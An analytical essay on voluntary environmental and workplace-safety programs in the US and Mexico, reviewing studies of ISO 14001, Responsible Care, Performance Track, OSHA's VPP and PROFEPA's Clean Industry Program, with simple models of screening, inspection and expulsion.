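If the law has a 10 percent chance of passing, the group doesn't campaign because it would probably lose. At 20 percent, a small cut by the industry is enough to deter a campaign. At 40 percent, deterring one takes a large cut, but the law will still probably fail, so the industry makes no cut and waits. A moderate threat can therefore be worse for the environment than a weak one.

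Many programs were not backed by a serious threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) traces a group of American climate programs to the 1993 defeat of President Clinton's energy tax, which industry lobbies had organized against. The administration replaced the tax with subsidies and voluntary measures. EPA officials told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used such programs where it had no legal authority to regulate. Johnson & Johnson joined several of them, mainly for the free advice, software and technical data. If no law is coming, firms gain nothing from trying to pre-empt one, so a sponsor has to attract members with benefits like these.

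### ISO 14001 and compliance

Setting up a management system that meets ISO 14001 and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Firms with poor records can join and be certified without showing that their compliance has improved.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities with substantial air pollution, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with clean air rules. They controlled for its inspections, penalties and compliance in 1995 and 1996. They estimate that certification reduced the share of time a facility was out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

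Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. With other traits held at their averages, a facility that had been out of compliance about half the time had a 1.8 percent chance of certifying, compared with 1 percent for facilities that always complied and for those that never did. Potoski and Prakash suggest that facilities with perfect records may already have had a good reputation, and that the worst ones may have found the standard too expensive. More frequent inspections also made joining more likely.

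The correction for selection implies that the unmeasured traits that led facilities to certify also made them somewhat more likely to break the rules. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and others 12.5 percent, a gap of about 1 point. If certification really lowered their rate by more than 7 points, certified facilities would have done clearly worse than the others without it. This evidence suggests that ISO 14001 attracted facilities that needed more oversight than average and improved their compliance enough that they needed slightly less than other facilities.

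That conclusion depends heavily on the correction. The correction assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that air rules mostly govern equipment and paperwork, not the quantity emitted, but a plant with large emissions may also have more equipment that can fail. They report that the result does not depend on this assumption and that simpler methods also showed better compliance among members. Timing is another weakness, because some facilities may have obtained their certificates late in 2001, in which case the study counts some of their performance before joining as performance under the standard.

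Ann Terlaak's summary in the EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making* is less favorable, reporting that ISO 14001 attracts both good and poor performers and is not a reliable sign of superior performance. Companies with several plants tend to certify the better ones, which satisfies critics at the lowest cost and leaves the worst plants unchanged. She also found that the standard did not substantially improve poor performers. Her data covered toxic releases, whereas Potoski and Prakash measured compliance, and a better filing system could well improve compliance without changing releases.

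### Responsible Care and the case for audits

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its management practices are similar to those in ISO 14001. The association requires its members to participate, so a company may join the program because it wants a lobbyist in Washington, regardless of its opinion of the code.

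The program's record on pollution is poor. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that joining did not appear to reduce members' emissions. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents. Members may have focused on preventing accidents because an accident had damaged the industry's reputation. An accident at one company also harms the others, which gives the association a strong reason to press its members on safety.

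Defenders of voluntary programs reply that Responsible Care was a badly designed club, and that outside audits and expulsion can fix such clubs. Potoski and Prakash similarly suggest that ISO 14001 works because its management system catches violations that arise from ignorance, while its outside auditors discourage deliberate ones. The managers and regulators they interviewed often said that the audits prevented shirking, but the study has no direct evidence of why certified facilities complied better.

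The Responsible Care record supports half of this reply. The association threatened to expel companies that consistently fell short, but King and Lenox called their study *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, and the association did not require outside certification during the years covered by the two pollution studies. A club without audits or credible expulsion failed to reduce pollution, as van 't Veld and Kotchen's model would predict, but this does not show that audits would have made it succeed.

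The comparison between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 that defenders rely on is weaker than it looks, because the two programs were judged by different measures. ISO 14001 did well on compliance, while Responsible Care did badly on emissions. When Terlaak judged ISO 14001 by toxic releases, it did not look much better than Responsible Care, even though only ISO 14001 was audited. ISO 14001 also doesn't show that expulsion works. Potoski and Prakash note that it seems to have no way of punishing members that break its rules, apart from the annual audit needed to keep the certificate.

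Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash provided better evidence on expulsion in 2003 by comparing four trade-association programs. They found signs of adverse selection, meaning that dirtier firms were more likely to join, where the association had no explicit sanctions, but not where it was prepared to expel members. This suggests that expulsion affects who applies as well as how members behave. With only four programs, though, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern. Lenox and Nash also point out that expulsion may be the only punishment a voluntary program has, because a firm can avoid any other by leaving. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how much members value the benefits they would lose.

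### Free entry and late joiners

Many members can fail to meet a club's requirements when it charges nothing and expels nobody, as happened in the EPA's WasteWise program. Members had to register, set goals for reducing their waste and report their progress every year. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, found that only about 150 members, roughly 20 percent, reported their results in 1999. The EPA had not dropped any member for failing to report, and members could advertise their membership whether or not they reported.

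Delmas and Keller surveyed all 947 members and received 106 responses. Members that had joined to improve relations with the EPA and learn about reducing waste were more likely to report, and those that had joined because membership was free were less likely to. This fits the theory of clubs. The EPA knew who had reported, so a member that wanted the agency's goodwill had to report. The public could not easily check who had reported, and members that cared about their public image were no more likely to report than others.

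Support from the chief executive also made reporting more likely. Members that already belonged to local or regional waste programs reported less often, perhaps because they had learned that such programs do little enforcement. About 60 percent of the respondents were reporting to the EPA, three times the share in the whole program, so the findings apply mainly to the more diligent members.

Members that joined in 1999 reported less than those that joined in 1994, which Delmas and Keller interpret as newcomers learning that nothing happens to free riders. But the survey went out in December 1999 and January 2000, when some of the newest members may not yet have had a year's results to report. If the lesson had spread gradually, members that joined between 1995 and 1998 should also have reported less than the first ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

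Climate Challenge is a better test because it measured emissions. Electric utilities in the program promised the US Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gases. Eric Welch and colleagues found in 2000 that members had not reduced their carbon dioxide emissions more than other utilities. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho later found that early joiners had reduced their emissions more than nonmembers, while late joiners had made little real effort. The early joiners' reductions were therefore not visible in the average for all members.

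We would expect this pattern if utilities joined both to pre-empt a law and to improve their reputations. The first to join faced more political pressure, and their efforts helped show that the industry was acting. By the time the others joined, the program already had a good reputation, and one more utility's effort made little difference to the chance of a law. A regulator that gave every member the same relief would have rewarded the late joiners for what the early ones did. The date a utility joined would have been a better guide to its contribution than membership alone.

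### Metal finishers under threat of a rule

Metal-finishing shops coat and plate parts for other manufacturers. The EPA proposed limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. At the end of 1997, between the two proposals, it started the Strategic Goals Program with the industry's trade associations. Members promised to reach several targets by 2002, including cutting metal releases to air and water by 50 percent and organic toxic releases by 90 percent from 1992 levels. They received free environmental audits, technical help and interns to fill in the program's paperwork.

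Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 members with 134 non-members. Belonging to the main trade association raised a facility's chance of joining by 38 percentage points. Facilities were also more likely to join in states with stricter regulation and, in some versions of the analysis, if the proposed rule covered more of their emissions. Past violations and penalties had no detectable effect on whether a facility joined. Members averaged 2.17 violations over five years and non-members 2.19, so a regulator could not have used membership to find the firms with the best records.

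Between 1995 and 2003, average toxic air releases fell by 7 percent among members and 56 percent among outsiders. Outsiders' average releases had started nearly three times as high, mainly because of a few very large polluters. After adjusting for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found no significant effect of the program over the whole period. Members did worse than outsiders up to 2000 and better afterwards. The later improvement came as the EPA toughened its proposal, when members had most reason to show that the voluntary program was working. They may also have needed a few years to put the technical advice to use.

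Brouhle and colleagues attribute much of the overall decline to the threat of the rule, because facilities that reduced the share of their emissions covered by it also reduced their total emissions more. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a facility that cuts a covered chemical for any reason lowers both its total and the covered share. The two would therefore tend to move together even without the threat. The rule also concerned wastewater, while Brouhle and colleagues measured releases to air. They reasonably assumed that the same changes in a plant often reduce both.

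In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule. By then, about 550 of the industry's roughly 3,400 facilities had joined the program. The agency said it made the exemption because the rule would have closed half of the independent shops, so the program may have had little to do with the decision. Facilities that had never joined received the same exemption as members.

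## Strict entry tests, larger rewards and few members

Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found that the EPA's voluntary programs with the largest rewards tended to have the fewest members, even though larger rewards should attract more firms when a regulator reserves its relief for members. Their explanation is that the EPA demanded more from applicants wherever it offered more, and the extra demands put off more firms than the extra rewards attracted.

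Their three case studies fit this pattern:

| Program | What a firm had to do to join | What the EPA offered | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Send a short letter promising to cut releases of at least one chemical by any amount | A certificate and publicity | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track | Complete a 22-page application, pass a compliance check and set new environmental goals | Publicity, low priority for routine inspections and modest exemptions from some rules | About 550 |
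| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with regulators and community groups, then wait for a rule written for its site | Waivers of individual regulations | About 50 |

Project XL's waivers could be valuable. Intel avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at a plant in Arizona, which was estimated to save it several million dollars. But a study of eleven early projects found that the average proposal cost the company about $350,000 and the EPA's regional offices another $111,000. President Clinton had said that the EPA would complete 50 agreements in the first year, but it took five years to do so.

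Coglianese and Nash also used a scale of 1 to 3 to score the 29 membership programs that the EPA was running in 2004 on how strict their entry rules were and how much they offered members. Four programs offered the highest level of benefits. Three of them had the strictest entry rules, and none had the easiest. SunWise, which teaches schoolchildren about the dangers of the sun, was at one extreme. It required little more than an online form and had about 13,000 members. At the other extreme, Sustainable Futures relaxed some chemical-testing requirements for firms that took a training course and submitted five to ten risk assessments. Three businesses had qualified after nearly three years.

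This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only four programs offered large benefits, and the comparison does not adjust for how many organizations could have joined each program. Any school could join SunWise, while Sustainable Futures was useful only to firms developing new chemicals. The closest to a controlled comparison is between two awards for indoor air quality in schools, which offered similar benefits. The award that was easier to win had 54 members and the harder one had 44, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

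The ranking also depends on what the EPA promised, which was not always what members received. The 33/50 program ranks lowest because it officially offered no relief, yet Innes and Sam estimated that its members' inspections fell by as much as 37 percent. Performance Track ranks higher, although most states never delivered the lighter inspection it advertised. Ranking the programs by the relief members received might reverse the order of these two, which would resolve part of the paradox.

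The explanation for the strict entry rules is more convincing. An agency that praises a firm and relaxes its oversight will be embarrassed if the firm then has a serious accident, and may face hearings or lose funding. Environmental groups also objected more strongly as the EPA offered members more. So officials who wanted to offer relief had good reason to screen applicants strictly. Coglianese and Nash therefore predict that government programs offering substantial relief will stay small.

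A program's small membership would not matter much to inspectors if its members were the firms that needed the least oversight. Performance Track is the best-studied test of whether a strict entry process selects those firms.

### Performance Track

In 2000 the EPA started the National Environmental Performance Track, which it called its flagship voluntary program. An applicant needed a formal environmental management system, a record of sustained compliance and some contact with its local community. It also had to choose two to four improvements beyond what the law required, work toward them for three years and report its progress annually. To stay a member after that, it had to apply for renewal and set new goals.

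The EPA rejected fairly few applicants. It had turned down 165 of the 755 facilities that had applied by January 2007, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). Far more facilities never applied, although about 65,000 had compliance records clean enough to qualify and nearly 5,600 had an ISO 14001 certificate, which satisfied the requirement for a management system. The entry test kept the program small mainly by discouraging applications, and many managers told Coglianese and Nash that the paperwork was not worth the trouble.

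The promised relief was modest. Members could store hazardous waste without a permit for 180 days instead of the usual 90, and could report less often on some air pollutants. The EPA estimated that its exemptions would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years. Some managers did not want the longer storage period because keeping more waste on site increases the risk of a spill.

Fewer inspections would probably have been worth more, but they depended mostly on the states. The program had reported that only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members low priority for inspection, though the number may have been somewhat higher, because the EPA later said that its published chart of state incentives was incomplete. Federal inspections of members declined, but state inspections largely did not.

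By January 2007, the EPA had admitted roughly 590 facilities and asked 45 of them to leave, 20 because they did not submit reports and 25 because their management systems fell short. It refused to renew another 16. But as of August 2006, it had not asked any facility to leave over compliance violations.

Missing an environmental goal was not grounds for removal either, because the EPA encouraged members to set goals they might not reach. Of 30 sampled members that had finished a three-year term, only 2 had met all their goals. Still, the full sample of 40 improved by an average of 16 percent on the measures they had chosen. Since members reported only on those measures, nobody could tell whether they did worse on others.

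### Whether Performance Track's members were better than outsiders

The EPA Office of Inspector General compared its sample with other facilities in the same industries. Of the 35 members that inspectors had visited in the previous five years, 22 had no compliance problems and did better than their industry's average on every measure. Of the 27 members that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than the average. The office concluded that most members were top performers but that some did not belong in a program for leaders.

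Beating an industry average is easier than it seems, because most facilities do better than the average when many have no violations and a few have a lot. If 60 percent of all inspected facilities had clean records, about 60 percent of facilities picked at random would beat their industry's average, close to the 63 percent in the sample. Toxic releases present the same problem, because a few very large polluters can raise the average well above what a typical plant emits.

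In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied five sets of members and matched nonmembers, and surveyed a much larger group. They found little evidence that members performed better than similar facilities in their industries. Members differed in how much they valued government recognition and how readily they sought contact with regulators and the community. Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverted".

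The joining condition would predict roughly this result, because the relief was small and the paperwork considerable, so a facility had to get most of its benefit from recognition. Careful and careless facilities may value recognition about equally, in which case membership would be a poor indicator of compliance. An extroverted facility may be easier for a regulator to work with, but it does not necessarily have fewer violations.

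The entry test may still have helped. In 2006, an earlier study by the same researchers found that the facilities the EPA accepted had better environmental records than those it rejected. If members were also no better than similar facilities that never applied, the applicants as a group may have been somewhat worse than those facilities, and the screening may only have made up the difference. This is speculative, because five matched sets are too few to rule out a modest advantage for members.

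By 2008 the program had critics in Congress and among environmental groups. In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, who was about to be nominated to run the EPA, called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". The agency formally ended the program in May 2009, when it had 547 members. Of these, 142 belonged to five organizations, including 3M, Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service. At least fifteen states were still running similar programs in 2014.

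### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The EPA had modeled Performance Track on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, a workplace-safety scheme that began in 1982 and still runs. The OSHA scheme offers firmer relief, because it exempts member worksites from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects them after a death or serious injury, or when workers complain about a hazard.

GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes the entry rules. A worksite must have had a full safety management system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved workers, training and regular searches for hazards. OSHA must not have cited it for a willful violation in the previous three years, and its injury and illness rates must be below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site, checking its injury records and interviewing employees. Nearly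 all members in the federally run part of the program belong to its top tier, Star, and OSHA reviews Star sites again every three to five years.

OSHA's program more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 worksites to 2,174. A program with strict entry tests and real regulatory relief can therefore still grow, although its members remained a small share of the country's worksites, which number about 8.6 million. OSHA had given each of its regional offices a yearly target for new members. In 2008 it also made the injury test easier by letting a worksite compare its injury rates with the industry average from any one of the three most recent years.

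Checks on existing members did not keep up. From January 2003 to August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member worksites. GAO found nothing in the program's files to show that OSHA had considered whether those sites should stay, so it asked the regional officials and read the separate inspection files:

- Seventeen sites stayed in the program until their next regular review. One of them had three separate fatal accidents.
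- Five went on one-year conditional status.
- Five withdrew voluntarily.
- Three were still waiting for OSHA to finish its investigation.

One site kept its Star status after receiving seven serious violations related to a death and a violation for discrepancies in its injury logs.

These deaths support the criticism that a fatal accident, the clearest warning a safety regulator can get, often had no effect on membership. They do not show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces. Member sites employed about 520,000 people in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so 32 deaths over that period come to about 1 per 100,000 workers a year. The national figure for 2007 was about 4, though it includes dangerous work such as farming and fishing, and OSHA's list of deaths at member sites was missing at least one site.

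Less dramatic warning signs also had little effect. In 2007, 12 percent of members had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One site's rate was 10.0 when the industry average was 2.4. Another had been above average for five straight years and was still in the Star tier. OSHA required such sites to have a plan for reducing injuries, but its national office did not check whether its regional offices enforced this.

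The injury rates were unreliable. In 35 percent of the cases GAO could compare, the rate a site reported differed from the one OSHA's reviewers recorded. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees said managers used the program's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries. An entry test based on self-reported injuries can therefore reward sites for hiding injuries as well as for preventing them.

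OSHA accepted GAO's recommendations. In June 2009 the U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, announced a review of the program and of how OSHA divided its resources between cooperation and enforcement. In August, *Improving OSHA's Administration of VPP* (Barab, 2009) gave the regional offices 30 days to make a first set of changes. OSHA also stopped its review teams from telling applicants whether they would recommend approval, which should make it easier for a team to say no.

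The program survived, unlike Performance Track, and had 2,339 member worksites in October 2013. In June 2026 OSHA reorganized its requirements to match the agency's general advice on safety programs, and the members' association welcomed the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). OSHA had started a second program, with three steps, that March. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (2026) reported advice that employers weigh the benefits of joining against the enforcement risks. Firms apparently still worry that joining could bring more scrutiny.

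### What an entry test can miss

An entry test measures a firm's past record, and a good record is partly luck, especially at small worksites. Suppose an industry averages 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a worksite's true risk is 25 percent higher. With 50 workers, the worksite has about a 24 percent chance of recording a rate below the industry average over three years. With 500 workers, the chance is only about 3 percent. Between 2003 and 2008, the share of OSHA's members with no more than about 100 workers rose from 28 to 39 percent, so the injury test was probably becoming less informative as the program grew. Inspectors therefore have to use the site visit to identify dangerous worksites that passed the injury test by luck.

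Firms also change after they join. Suppose a program admits 100 members, all of them careful, and each year 5 percent of the remaining careful members become careless, perhaps because a new manager cuts the safety budget. After five years, about 23 of the 100 are careless. A stricter entry test would not have helped, because every member was careful when it joined. Regulatory relief could speed up the decline by giving members less reason to take care.

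Later checks help only if the regulator acts on them. If this program reviewed every member in the third year and expelled the careless ones, about 10 percent of its remaining members would be careless after five years. If it instead visited a random tenth of its members each year, about as many as Performance Track did, the figure would be 18 percent. If it reviewed members but expelled none, the figure would still be 23 percent.

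Agencies may be reluctant to expel members for the same reason that they screen applicants strictly. Expelling a firm amounts to admitting that the agency was wrong to praise it and relax oversight. An official with a recruitment target has a further reason to keep a doubtful member. A fixed rule, such as automatic suspension after a serious violation, would limit officials' discretion.

### The cost of checking members

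Relief frees inspectors for riskier firms only if reviewing members takes less staff time than inspecting them would have. If an inspection takes I staff-days and a review takes R, and the regulator reviews a member with probability r in a given year, the staff time it saves per member each year is

(p0 − p1) × I − r × R

OSHA's first review of a worksite takes 12 to 20 staff-days, excluding preparation. If later reviews take as long and happen every four years, they require 3 to 5 staff-days per member each year. If a routine inspection takes 6 staff-days and members are spared all such inspections, the program saves time only at worksites that OSHA would otherwise have inspected every year or two. OSHA cannot visit many of the country's 8.6 million worksites that often. It saves staff time by using trained volunteers from other member sites as reviewers, but members then partly judge one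 another.

Performance Track looks worse by this measure. It had about 28 full-time staff for 417 members, or about three and a half weeks of work per member each year, plus $2.2 million for grants and contracts. Much of that went to recruitment and events. Even so, the inspections it prevented could hardly have taken that much time, because most states kept inspecting members as before. Programs like these are easier to justify if their reviews make workplaces safer or cleaner than inspections would, but neither agency had shown that they did.

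Regulators could make fewer visits by using compliance records to choose which members to review. In November 2006 the EPA's compliance database listed 500 Performance Track facilities, 20 of which had a current significant violation. All 20 were among the 67 facilities that had broken an environmental rule in at least five quarters, mostly within the previous three years. Visiting those 67 would have covered all 20, while visiting 50 facilities at random would have covered about 2. The program did not use this measure, and its staff said the database contained many errors.

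This method also depends on inspections to supply the records. Five of the 40 members in the EPA Office of Inspector General's sample, including two chemical plants, had not been inspected in five years. All five would have passed such a check even if they had broken the law. As a regulator waives more inspections, more members can pass without complying.

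## What happens to firms that stay out

A regulator that inspects members less often can use the saved visits to inspect outsiders more. In the earlier example with 50 visits a year and 100 firms, inspections per outsider rise from 0.5 to 0.8 a year once half the firms have joined, even though the outsiders' behavior hasn't changed.

Staying out can also make a firm look suspicious. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of careful firms and 10 percent of careless ones join, 12 careful and 36 careless firms stay out. The chance that a visit to an outsider finds a violation rises from 30 to about 48 percent, so inspectors have good reason to inspect outsiders first. But the 12 careful outsiders, which may just have disliked the paperwork, get the extra visits too.

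Inspectors can infer much from a firm's absence only if the program is large. If only 8 percent of careful firms and 1 percent of careless ones join, almost the whole industry stays out, and inspectors find violations at 31 percent of the outsiders they visit instead of 30 percent. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the facilities with clean enough records had joined Performance Track, so an inspector could have learned almost nothing from a facility's absence.

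### When the pressure brings in more members

Each firm that joins leaves more of the regulator's visits for the firms outside, which makes joining more attractive to them. Suppose there are 100 firms and the regulator makes 50 visits, all to outsiders, each costing the firm an average of 40 in lost time and fines. Joining costs the best-placed firm 1, the next one 2, and so on up to 100. Before anyone joins, visits cost firms an average of 20 each, so 20 firms join to avoid them. The 50 visits now fall on 80 outsiders, which raises the average to 25 and brings in five more firms. The process stops at 27 members, because the next firm would have to pay 28 to save a little over 27.

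If a visit cost 60 instead of 40, each round of joining would raise the saving enough to bring in another, until all 100 firms had joined and the regulator could no longer learn anything from membership. Joining would stop at 60 members if the regulator never visited a firm more than once a year. It would also stop early if the regulator cut its inspection budget instead of redirecting the visits.

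Outsiders can also respond by obeying the law without joining. An inspection costs a firm much less if the inspector finds nothing wrong. More inspections can therefore lead violators to comply while hardly affecting whether firms that would comply anyway seek a certificate. The most detailed study of how a program affects outsiders reports that this happened in Mexico.

### Three choices for a Mexican plant

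Mexico's federal environmental enforcement agency, PROFEPA, started the Clean Industry Program in the early 1990s and opened it to private firms around 1997. Each plant hires a private auditor licensed by PROFEPA, and the agency does not penalize the plant for violations the auditor finds while the plant is correcting them. A certificate exempts a plant from routine inspections for at least two years, but a complaint can still lead to an inspection. Only 228 plants had certificates by 2000, many of them owned by the state oil company, but 2,568 had them by 2007.

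Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, modeled the program as a choice among three options, each with its own cost:

- violating the limits: p × F
- complying without a certificate: C + d
- complying with a certificate: μ + αC + βd

Here p is the chance of inspection and F is the fine. C is the part of the compliance cost that is the same for all plants in a sector, and d is the extra cost specific to each plant. PROFEPA knows C but not d, so it sets one inspection rate for each sector. The constants μ, α and β are included because a certificate can cost more or less than plain compliance. The audit fee raises its cost, while marketing value, better credit terms and freedom from inspection lower it.

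Before certificates exist, a plant complies if d is below pF − C. The agency gains A from every compliant plant and pays B for every inspection, so it raises p in each sector until

A × F × f(pF − C) = B

where f measures how many plants are close to the point of switching. If plants' own costs are spread the same way in every sector, this happens at the same value of pF − C everywhere. Dirty sectors get more inspections, just enough to offset their higher costs, and the share of plants that comply is equal across sectors. Economists use similar reasoning to test whether police search motorists of different races fairly.

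The agency no longer has to inspect certified plants, so the more plants in a sector are certified, the fewer extra visits it needs to raise the inspection rate for the rest. In a sector of 100 plants, raising that rate by 10 percentage points takes 10 extra visits if none are certified and 7 if 30 are.

The next table uses the invented values F = 100, μ = 0, α = 0.8 and β = 2. Before certificates, the agency's best cutoff for d is 15 in both sectors. The last two rows also assume that extra costs follow an exponential distribution, with many plants having small ones and a few having very large ones.

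| | Chocolate (C = 5) | Cement (C = 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate before certificates | 20% | 50% |
| Plants that comply before certificates | d below 15 | d below 15 |
| Plants that get a certificate | d below 1 | d below 7 |
| Inspection rate for uncertified plants afterwards | 21% | 57% |
| Plants that comply afterwards | d below 16 | d below 22 |

In this example, every plant that gets a certificate was already complying. The whole improvement comes from plants that never join, mostly cement plants with a d between 15 and 22, which now find violating too risky. The higher inspection rate doesn't add members, because the plants on the edge of joining would comply anyway. In a sector with much higher costs, some members would be plants that had violated before.

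Foster and Gutierrez compare the program to a tax on a sector's high-cost plants and a subsidy for its low-cost ones. The government can run the program without knowing which plants have high costs and which have low costs.

### Which plants joined

The example assumes that β is above 1, which makes a certificate especially expensive for plants with high costs of their own. Foster and Gutierrez give a reason to expect this. Mexico's limits apply to emissions per unit of capacity, so a plant can meet them by running its dirty machines less. Auditors look at the machines themselves and may require new ones. If dirty machines emit twice the limit, a plant could comply by running them half the time, but to be certified it might have to replace them all. The more dirty machines it has, the larger the difference. New equipment also makes it cheaper to keep complying, which reduces the risk of leaving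 the plant uninspected for two years.

If β were between 0 and 1, plants with moderate costs might join instead, and if it were negative, the worst plants would. Foster and Gutierrez could not observe any plant's costs, so they used inspection and certification records for 160 manufacturing sectors to work out which case applied. Heavily inspected sectors included cement, paint and explosives, and lightly inspected ones included shoes, wine and chocolate.

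| Share of plants inspected, 1992–95 | Inspections that found violations, 1992–95 | Inspections that found violations, 2003–06 | Plants certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2% | 84% | 50% | 4% |
| 2–10% | 79% | 65% | 3% |
| 10–30% | 81% | 65% | 6% |
| More than 30% | 83% | 67% | 10% |

The second column fits the prediction well, since inspectors found violations about equally often in clean and dirty sectors. Certificates were more common in the dirty sectors. After certification began, violation rates at the plants that stayed uncertified were again similar across sectors, except in the least inspected ones. In the model, these results can all hold only if the certified plants have the lowest compliance costs in their sector.

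That conclusion is inferred from sector averages and is only as reliable as the model. In the model, the patterns can hold only if plants' costs follow an exponential distribution, a result Foster and Gutierrez call "striking and perhaps a bit unnerving" because nothing else suggests it. The 50 percent figure in the top row also does not fit neatly.

### Whether inspectors moved

Under the model, inspection rates should rise most, or fall least, in the dirty sectors. In the raw data, the sectors that PROFEPA had inspected most instead saw the largest relative declines. Foster and Gutierrez attribute this to noise, because a sector with an unusually high count in one period tends to have a lower one in the next. When they used American inspection rates for the same industries to identify the dirty sectors, the relationship reversed and matched the prediction. The pattern did not appear in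 the change from 1992–95 to 1995–96, before the program was open to most private firms.

This evidence is reasonable but not strong. With all controls included, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Because it relies on American rates, the result could also reflect PROFEPA adopting American priorities in those years for reasons unrelated to certificates.

Inspections in the average sector fell from about 32 per 100 plants in 1992–95 to 18 in 2003–06. Most outsiders were therefore probably not inspected more often than before, although inspections of those in dirty sectors fell less than they otherwise would have.

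### What happened to the air

Mexico had no reliable emissions records for most plants, so Foster and Gutierrez used satellite measurements of how much light airborne particles block. They compared 2000 with 2006 in 2,737 postal areas. Air quality improved more in areas whose industries had gained inspections relative to others, but no more in areas with more certified plants. They conclude that the program had little effect on certified plants' emissions but reduced emissions overall by letting PROFEPA target its inspections better.

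The direction of the inspection effect is more believable than its size. In the simplest comparison, the effect is small and significant only at the 10 percent level. Foster and Gutierrez then used a plant's distance from the nearest auditors, which affects how easily it can get certified, to isolate the changes in inspections that came from certification. This made the estimate about thirty times larger. With the larger estimate, a 10 percent increase in certification reduces particle pollution by 4.5 percent, compared with about 0.14 percent using the simple estimate.

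The finding that certified plants changed little is also uncertain. Only about 1 percent of plants in the average postal area had a certificate, so a modest improvement at those plants would be hard to detect by satellite. In an earlier draft with the same title, Foster and Gutierrez (2009) found that air quality improved near certified plants too.

The earlier draft contains a useful test of the effect on outsiders. PROFEPA rarely inspects plants with fewer than about ten employees, so small plants in heavily certified sectors should have had no new reason to clean up. Air quality improved more where the larger plants belonged to heavily certified sectors, but not where the small plants did. An industry-wide change in technology would be less likely to produce that difference, unless large plants adopted it first.

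Foster, Gutierrez and Kumar studied the combined effect on members and outsiders in *Voluntary Compliance, Pollution Levels, and Infant Mortality in Mexico* (2009). Particle pollution and infant deaths from respiratory disease both fell more in municipalities where a larger share of plants had certificates. Infant deaths from external causes, such as accidents, showed no such pattern, as one would expect if cleaner air was responsible. Their preferred estimate is that certification reduced respiratory deaths among infants by 16 percent. This seems too large for a program that had certified half a percent of establishments in the average municipality, even if those were the biggest ones. Their simpler estimates imply a reduction of about 2 percent.

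Investors seem to have noticed the certificates too. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, a short 2013 paper by Foster and Gutierrez, examined 25 dates on which plants owned by four listed companies were certified. Their shares rose by about 1 percent on those days, though four companies are very few to generalize from. Investors may have learned that the plants were cleaner than they had thought, or they may only have valued the two years without inspections.

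### Why members had more fines on their records

The program attracted plants that regulators had already fined, which seems to conflict with this picture of low-cost members. *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries* (Blackman 2007) compared 541 participants with about 61,000 other plants. PROFEPA had fined 20 percent of the participants and 4 percent of the others, and the participants' average fine was more than twice as large. A fine more than doubled a plant's chance of joining over the next three years.

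Comparing plants within their own sectors removes part of the conflict. In each sector of the invented example below, members are less likely than outsiders to have been fined in the past. Overall, they are twice as likely, because most members come from the sector where fines are common.

| Sector | Members with a past fine | Outsiders with a past fine |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
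| Chocolate | 0 of 10 (0%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Both | 4 of 30 (13%) | 32 of 480 (7%) |

A certified cement plant can be clean for a cement plant and still pollute more than a chocolate factory that never applied. Whether the program attracted the firms that need the least oversight depends on whether the regulator compares firms within an industry or across industries. PROFEPA already knew that cement plants were risky and inspected them accordingly, but the certificate could help it choose which ones to inspect.

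But the mix of sectors can't be the whole explanation, because Blackman's estimate of the effect of a fine controls for plants' other characteristics. Before certification, about 82 percent of inspections in the average sector found violations, so a fine was mainly evidence that an inspector had visited, and only weak evidence that the plant was worse than its neighbors. The fine may also have made the plant clean up, in which case, Foster and Gutierrez suggest, a certificate would have cost it little extra. Such a plant would have both a bad record and a low cost of compliance.

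A plant that inspectors have just caught in a violation may expect them back and join the program to avoid those visits. *Environmental deterrence in developing countries* found that Mexican inspectors do respond to a plant's own violations. The model rules out this motive by assuming that PROFEPA treats all plants in a sector alike, so if many plants joined for this reason, the program attracted more high-cost plants than the model implies. On the other hand, *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* found that a fine also roughly doubled a plant's chance of getting an ISO 14001 certificate, for about three years. ISO 14001 is a private standard whose sponsor can't exempt anyone from inspection, which suggests that fined plants wanted more than to avoid inspections.

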